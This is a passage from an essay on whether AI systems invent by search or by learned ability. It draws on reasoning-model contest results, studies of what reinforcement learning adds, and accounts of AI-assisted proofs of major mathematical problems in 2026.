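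OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a search that engineers designed with one that training produced. Both were tested on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. For o1-ioi, the engineers split each problem into its scored parts and sampled 10,000 programs for each part. They ran the programs on test inputs that the model had written, grouped those with identical outputs, and ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. For o3, the engineers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation.

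| System | How it chose submissions | Score (gold medal: about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 by grouping and ranking | 213 |
| o1-ioi | Up to 10,000, with no selection | 362 |
| o3 | The 50 that used the most computing | 396 |

o1-ioi's samples contained enough good programs for a gold medal, but the engineers' method failed to pick many of them out. o3 did more of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small cases and compared the outputs. According to OpenAI's paper, nobody designed this strategy, and it emerged from reinforcement learning. o3 had also had more training, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of that strategy by itself.

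Explicit search still helps weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used large-scale sampling, grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics.

Chollet was therefore roughly right about what o3 does, since it tries ideas, tests them and abandons some. He was probably wrong about the mechanism, because OpenAI's paper describes no AlphaZero-style tree search in o3 and attributes the behaviour to training. Some selection did take place outside the model. On ARC-AGI, for example, some procedure had to turn 1,024 samples into a final answer.

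Chollet also saw two differences between o3 and the program search he had recommended. In his view, a chain of thought can't be run as code, so another model has to judge it and may judge it badly, and o3 depended on worked solutions written or labelled by people. Neither difference has held up well as a general limit. The o-series models already ran code to check their work in programming contests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which developed effective patterns of reasoning without anyone programming them in.

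Later models use symbols more openly. While playing the version 3 games, Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for coloured mechanisms. When researchers also let it run code, it wrote maps, search algorithms and planners for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, a second for combat, a third for moving patrols and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Other systems explicitly require this kind of modelling. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a language-model agent that can build an executable model of a game, try to falsify it and plan with it. Tycho reached 100% on the public games in July 2026.

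In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) takes this as vindication, since he has argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. He also complains that little is known about how Astra works. He has a fair point about the usefulness of symbols. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and doesn't list a separate symbolic engine. If the list is complete, Astra learned to write things down symbolically through gradient training.

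### A dilemma about sampling

A chain of thought is a string of discrete tokens. A reasoning model can try several lines of thought and keep the one that passes its checks. Chollet's position has a problem whether or not this counts as discrete search.

If o3's process of proposing a program, testing it and starting again counts as search, then gradient descent can train a model to search. Chollet can still hold that solving a new problem requires search at the time, and the poor scores of base models on version 1 support him. He had also long recommended using a neural network to guide a search. But the contrast between curve fitting and search now describes whether a trained network must keep its first answer or can revise it, and no longer marks a limit on what gradient descent can produce.

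If reasoning models' chains of thought don't count as discrete search, perhaps because they are in ordinary language and a fitted network generates, evaluates and carries out each step, then anything these models invent is produced without discrete search. The mathematical proofs of 2026 would then be likely counterexamples to the claim that only discrete search can produce inventions.

In 2024 Chollet called o3 a form of "deep learning-guided program search". This lets him keep his claim about program search but risks making it empty. A language model writes every text by choosing a series of discrete tokens, so if that alone were search, any text it wrote would be the result of search. A stricter standard would require the system to produce more than one candidate for the same problem and reject some of them after a test. By that standard, o3 searched in its programming contest, but a model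 that wrote a correct proof at the first attempt would have found it without searching.

This standard makes the claim testable in principle. Researchers could look for successful answers with no abandoned attempts, or stop a model from revising its work and see how many successes disappear. Outsiders can't easily do this with the leading models, because companies such as OpenAI hide the full reasoning. Researchers would also need to look inside the network, because a transcript with no abandoned attempts doesn't prove that no search took place. The Sokoban agent planned ahead in its internal values without writing anything down.

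### What reinforcement learning adds

A model could search well and still find only answers that its original training had made possible. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only raise the odds of answers the base model already gave occasionally.

The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives a reason to suspect the second. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. In a simplified version, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones score 0.75 and the others −0.25. A gradient step then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model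 learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in 1,000, that happens more than 99% of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model, which is where new abilities would matter most.

To separate better odds from new abilities, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p each time,

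pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 60% of attempts but never solves B.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

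The trained model's success rate on a single attempt is five times the base model's, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model would probably have solved within 100 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained by reinforcement learning, and made similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up by tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. As training went on, the success rate of single attempts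 rose, but the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they examined helps models find existing lines of reasoning more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve.

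One objection is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful attempts at the hardest problems. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Luck is less of a concern in the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued later in 2025 that the problem remains serious for mathematics. When they counted an attempt as correct only if another language model approved the reasoning as well as the answer, the trained model stayed ahead on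 the invitational examination even at large k.

A more basic difficulty is that it is unclear what it means for a base model to "contain" a solution. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce the right answer after an astronomical number of attempts. Suppose a proof takes ten independent steps and a base model gets each right 10% of the time. It will find the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts, so reinforcement learning on the whole proof would practically never get a reward. If the model instead practises single steps until it gets each right 90% of the time, it will find the whole proof in about 35% of attempts. Nobody would have found the proof without this training, even though in a sense it only made an already possible result more likely. Something similar happened on a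 small scale in the parity experiment in the last section, where reinforcement learning made occasional worked answers common enough for the model to learn a rule that ordinary training had missed.

Longer and more varied training has given different results from those of Yue and colleagues. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia presented ProRL, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To stop the model from settling on a few answers too early, the method limits how far it can drift from a reference copy, and replaces that copy from time to time. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong,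 the number of problems solved within many attempts stayed flat or fell, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, so ProRL does not show what reinforcement learning can add to a model trained only on ordinary text.

The same year, Lifan Yuan and colleagues designed a cleaner test that controlled what the model knew beforehand. They taught a language model made-up functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might double each letter, which together turn "ab" into "bbaa". They then rewarded the model for correctly applying two functions in a row. It learned to handle pairs it had not practised and longer chains than any in its training. The skill of combining functions also carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic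 operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced none of these effects.

This result bears on Chollet's account more directly than the pass@k comparisons do, because he says networks lack the ability to recombine known pieces for a new problem. Here a network acquired some of that ability through gradient steps. However, the problems specified which functions to apply and in what order, while an inventor usually has to work out which pieces are relevant.

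OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems that Yiyou Sun and colleagues published in 2025, tests that harder skill. It adapts Boden's categories of creativity to measure three kinds of generalisation:

- Exploratory problems need a familiar method on a harder case. A model might practise counting the rectangles that fit inside an octagon and then face a twelve-sided figure.
- Compositional problems need two methods that the model has practised only separately.
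- Transformative problems look familiar, but the usual method works badly and the solver needs a different one.

Reinforcement learning on Qwen models clearly improved exploratory generalisation, but it helped much less with compositional problems and hardly at all with transformative ones. Yuan and colleagues probably got a different result on composition because they rewarded their model for combining functions, whereas the models in OMEGA were trained on each skill alone and got no reward for combining them.

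If that explanation is right, giving models a better series of problems may help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training a model on a curriculum of progressively harder problems can take it beyond its base model. This fits the ten-step example, where practice on small steps made a previously unreachable proof likely. The people or system that designed the curriculum would then deserve part of the credit for what the model later finds.

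None of these experiments has shown reinforcement learning producing transformative generalisation, but the models in OMEGA and in the studies by Yue, Liu and Yuan were small and are now old. Outsiders can't repeat the pass@k comparison on the leading closed models because the companies don't release the base versions. Outsiders can only check whether those models solve problems whose answers weren't in any training data.

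## The mathematical proofs of 2026 as test cases

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so no model could have retrieved a proof from its training data. AI systems settled several other famous open problems that year. Most of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so their correctness is not in serious doubt. How well the proofs fit each of the three views depends on how the systems found them, and the companies have published much more about some cases than others.

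### Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can develop a singularity. In 2025 researchers used neural networks to find such singularities in related equations. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

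According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a new, unreleased model found the proof as follows.

1. Researchers divided copies of the model, called agents, into groups. The agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
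2. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out friction. In about 50 hours they proved that a singularity can form there without any outside force.
3. The researchers decided that Navier-Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler proof.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put these into new prompts.
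5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier-Stokes and 170 billion on everything else they tried. OpenAI announced no solution to the other five open Millennium problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that solving Navier-Stokes cost "millions of dollars".

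This was trial and selection on a very large scale. In OpenAI's account, Lean was used only once the agents had a complete proof, so until then the agents and Codex must have judged which ideas were promising, perhaps with some help from running code. Fitted networks therefore supplied much of the evaluation as well as the variation. Sutton's account allows this, but it differs from his clearest examples, in which the rules of a game or a proof checker determine what has worked.

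Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced singularities in the Euler equations with a smooth force the night before. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of hearing about their progress and adopting their method, and that OpenAI denies its researchers or agents saw the work.

On 20 November the pair released a proof that Navier-Stokes flows can develop a singularity with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their use of AI as heavy. Their work was much closer to an ordinary collaboration than OpenAI's run was. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, and he called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. The two then spent weeks making their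 September results readable. They haven't said how many attempts the models made, so it is hard to judge how much of the work was trial and error.

### An infinite cascade

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the main idea behind the September proofs without using AI. Tao (2026) explains it in a social media post. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the process repeats with a still finer ripple. If the first stage takes one second and each later stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into two seconds, and the flow can become singular at the end.

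A smooth force produces each layer, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to one that isn't smooth. Suppose the force for layer n is a wave with a height of 1/2ⁿ and a frequency of 4ⁿ. The heights add up to 1, but the steepest slope in layer n is about 2ⁿ, which grows without limit. If the heights shrank much faster, for example as 1/2 to the power n², the slopes would stay finite, and so would the slopes of the slopes. The difficulty is keeping the force this smooth while still making the flow blow up.

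By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown that a version of the Euler equations can develop singularities, but with a force that wasn't smooth enough. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work and seem to have supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. The terms in its equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

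Experts therefore see this proof as completing a human strategy rather than introducing a new one. The step was still hard, since the strategy's inventors had not managed it. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice if they had done it themselves.

### A failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function's input is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input for which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

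In August 2026 Anthropic published results from a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Howlett's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that a team asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude soon gave up and turned to a related question: what share of the zeta function's zeros can be proven to have a real part of 1/2? It tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the vetting to 60 subordinate agents, while the people involved did little more than tell it to keep going. It eventually raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts checked the paper, and Claude produced a formally verifiable version.

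This is the best-documented example of Sutton's process among the year's results, because Anthropic reported the failures too. It also comes closest to a machine choosing its own problem. Nobody had asked Claude for the share of zeros, although people had worked on that question for decades. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one. He saw no way for it to lead to the hypothesis itself.

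### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

The successful proof involved more human guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes. His timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had just published and ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions.

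Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. To show that a set of points is small, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros. If each point is a zero of multiplicity 10, and so counts ten times, there can be at most 100 points.

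A polynomial's derivatives show the multiplicity of its zeros. For example, (x − 2)² and its slope are both zero at x = 2, so the zero there counts twice. Whole numbers have no derivatives, which is one reason Stepanov's argument had not carried over to the original hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, using one lift for each unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this length to astonish other mathematicians.

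Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both known. Using a very long chain of theta lifts to imitate the key ingredient of Stepanov's method seems to be new, but so far the evidence for that is mainly Alpöge's own description, and he admits that he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics around the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it doesn't prove, and takes the rest from the Lean version.

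The proof has been checked far more thoroughly than it has been explained. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled all 17 million lines. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved never to accept an invalid proof.

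On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. The original was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be, the opposite of what a search that tries short candidates first would produce. Blind enumeration could not have reached even the short version, because with only two options per line there would be about 10²²⁸⁷⁸ possible proofs. Lean can check whether an intermediate step is correct but not whether it is useful, so Alpöge and Claude had to judge which steps would be useful.

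The second attempt succeeded where persistence alone had failed, but guidance may not be the only reason. The second attempt also had OpenAI's October result to build on, and may have used a stronger model. Alpöge's timeline records ideas and dates rather than the number of attempts.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made almost two decades earlier. The conjecture concerns how many bits of a random input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question about that input. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input's bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value.

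PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where each x is 0 or 1. A bit's influence is the average squared change in f when the bit flips. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes it by 0.1, for an influence of 0.01. Flipping x₁ matters only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.2²/2 = 0.02, and x₂ has the same influence. An ordinary computer can read x₄ first, then the most influential bit that remains, and so on until f hardly varies. Because influential bits always exist, it soon has a good estimate of the quantum computer's answer for most inputs. Quantum computers therefore can't answer such questions with exponentially fewer readings.

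PSI ran its own research system with copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. It then improved the result twice while working on related problems. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know what PSI's system contributed compared with the model. The system is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a tree search or just prompts the model repeatedly.

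Experts already understand this proof much better than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had settled a special case in August, have written an exposition of it. They told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". By their judgement, it is an excellent recombination, which is awkward for Chollet, who holds that inventors always recombine existing pieces and that a trained network alone can do too little of this.

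### The permanent and the determinant

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of another famous conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP. It compares two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand operations. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

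Both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound. Aaronson's first impression, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is that the two use similar techniques: an intricate compression step followed by diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation shows that something is missing from a list by making it differ from the first item in the first place, from the second item in the second place, and so on. Since diagonalisation is old, any new idea is probably in the compression step. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme developed to attack a version of this question.

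Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (3 December) confirms that Lean has verified both proofs. Neither that report nor Aaronson's post gives the number of agents, the running time or the amount of human help. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that the companies no longer issue press releases and just upload papers. The two proofs are similar, which suggests that any sufficiently strong model could have found the ingredients, but without an account of the runs, we can't tell how either model found them.

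### Evidence of a new method

The best candidate for a new method is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof was one of 372 results that the company released on 6 October. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, read it that night. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her messages, which say that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of storing information so that errors show up). The code was neither of the two standard ones, and she called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. Her first impression could change with closer study, but she knows the usual methods and is well placed to recognise an unfamiliar one.

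The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics. In Boden's terms, most of these proofs look exploratory, meaning that they produce new results within existing fields. Nobody yet understands the strangest proofs well enough to tell whether they will change a field.

### What did the searching

None of the published accounts describes an explicit search algorithm of the kind Chollet recommends, such as enumerating programs or running a tree search over the steps of a proof. The agents used models trained by gradient descent to propose ideas in ordinary mathematical prose. If "discrete search" means a human-programmed search over a formal language, the best-documented cases are strong evidence against the claim that only discrete search can invent.

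Chollet can still appeal to the broader meaning, which counts trying and rejecting lines of thought as discrete search. The Navier-Stokes run and Claude's 650 failed ideas fit that meaning well. But gradient descent produced the models that did this searching, as it does with reasoning models in general. Mathematics also suits the kind of recombination he describes, because centuries of published theorems form a library of exact, reusable pieces. Unlike DreamCoder, the models didn't have to build their own library.

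Algorithms are a more direct test, since they are exact programs. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The three report that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified and simplified the result. They don't mention a program search, although their short statement doesn't rule one out.

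Running and scoring candidate programs can find faster ways to multiply matrices, but it can't prove that no faster way exists, because that requires an argument about infinitely many methods. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications, applied repeatedly to blocks, multiplies n-by-n matrices in a number of operations that grows roughly as n^2.79. Theorists had already lowered the exponent to about 2.37 by other means. OpenAI proved in October that it can be lowered to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November that no method can do better.

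Sutton's view fits the documented runs best, although trained models did much of the evaluating. But the runs can't show that large numbers of attempts were necessary. The Navier-Stokes agents worked for up to 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for the Euler problem, and the harder problem may have needed more trials. OpenAI also says it launched the effort because its new model was much better than earlier ones. To separate the effect of the number of attempts from that of the better model, researchers would have to run an older model with the same 10,000 agents and the new model with only one.

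For Furman's camp, the proofs are evidence that gradient training can produce a source of valuable mathematical ideas. The proofs don't indicate how the networks produce these ideas, which might come from something like a compact program for building proofs or from an enormous number of overlapping habits. None of the published accounts includes a study of the model's internal values like those done on the chess and Sokoban networks, and outsiders can't study the strongest models this way because they are unreleased.

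People posed all of these problems, and sometimes the intermediate ones too. OpenAI's researchers added the Euler equations to the list and noticed that the solution might help with Navier-Stokes, so people chose what Stanley and Lehman call the stepping stone.

### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the goal is understanding, that solving problems is only a proxy for it, and that the companies' race to use famous problems as benchmarks harms the field.

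Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had made the argument about Navier-Stokes a few days before OpenAI's announcement. Tao (2026) wrote that engineers and weather forecasters already know how well the equations work in practice, so the answer itself would change little for them. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the ideas they expected to develop while solving it. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

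The objection is about what a proof is worth, so it affects what counts as an invention but isn't evidence for or against any method of finding proofs. By Koza's criteria, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis qualified as an invention once the checkers accepted it, because it solved a problem of indisputable difficulty. If an invention must also give people a method they can use, the proof is not yet a finished invention. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, told the Associated Press that the journey to real understanding would be "long and difficult" (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

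People can come to understand a machine's proof fairly quickly, however. Experts had a readable account of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof ready within days of the announcement, although they had started reading the proof before then. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed Claude's August result on the zeta function by a more intuitive method and then went beyond it. In Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, he compares Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully to learn how it got there.
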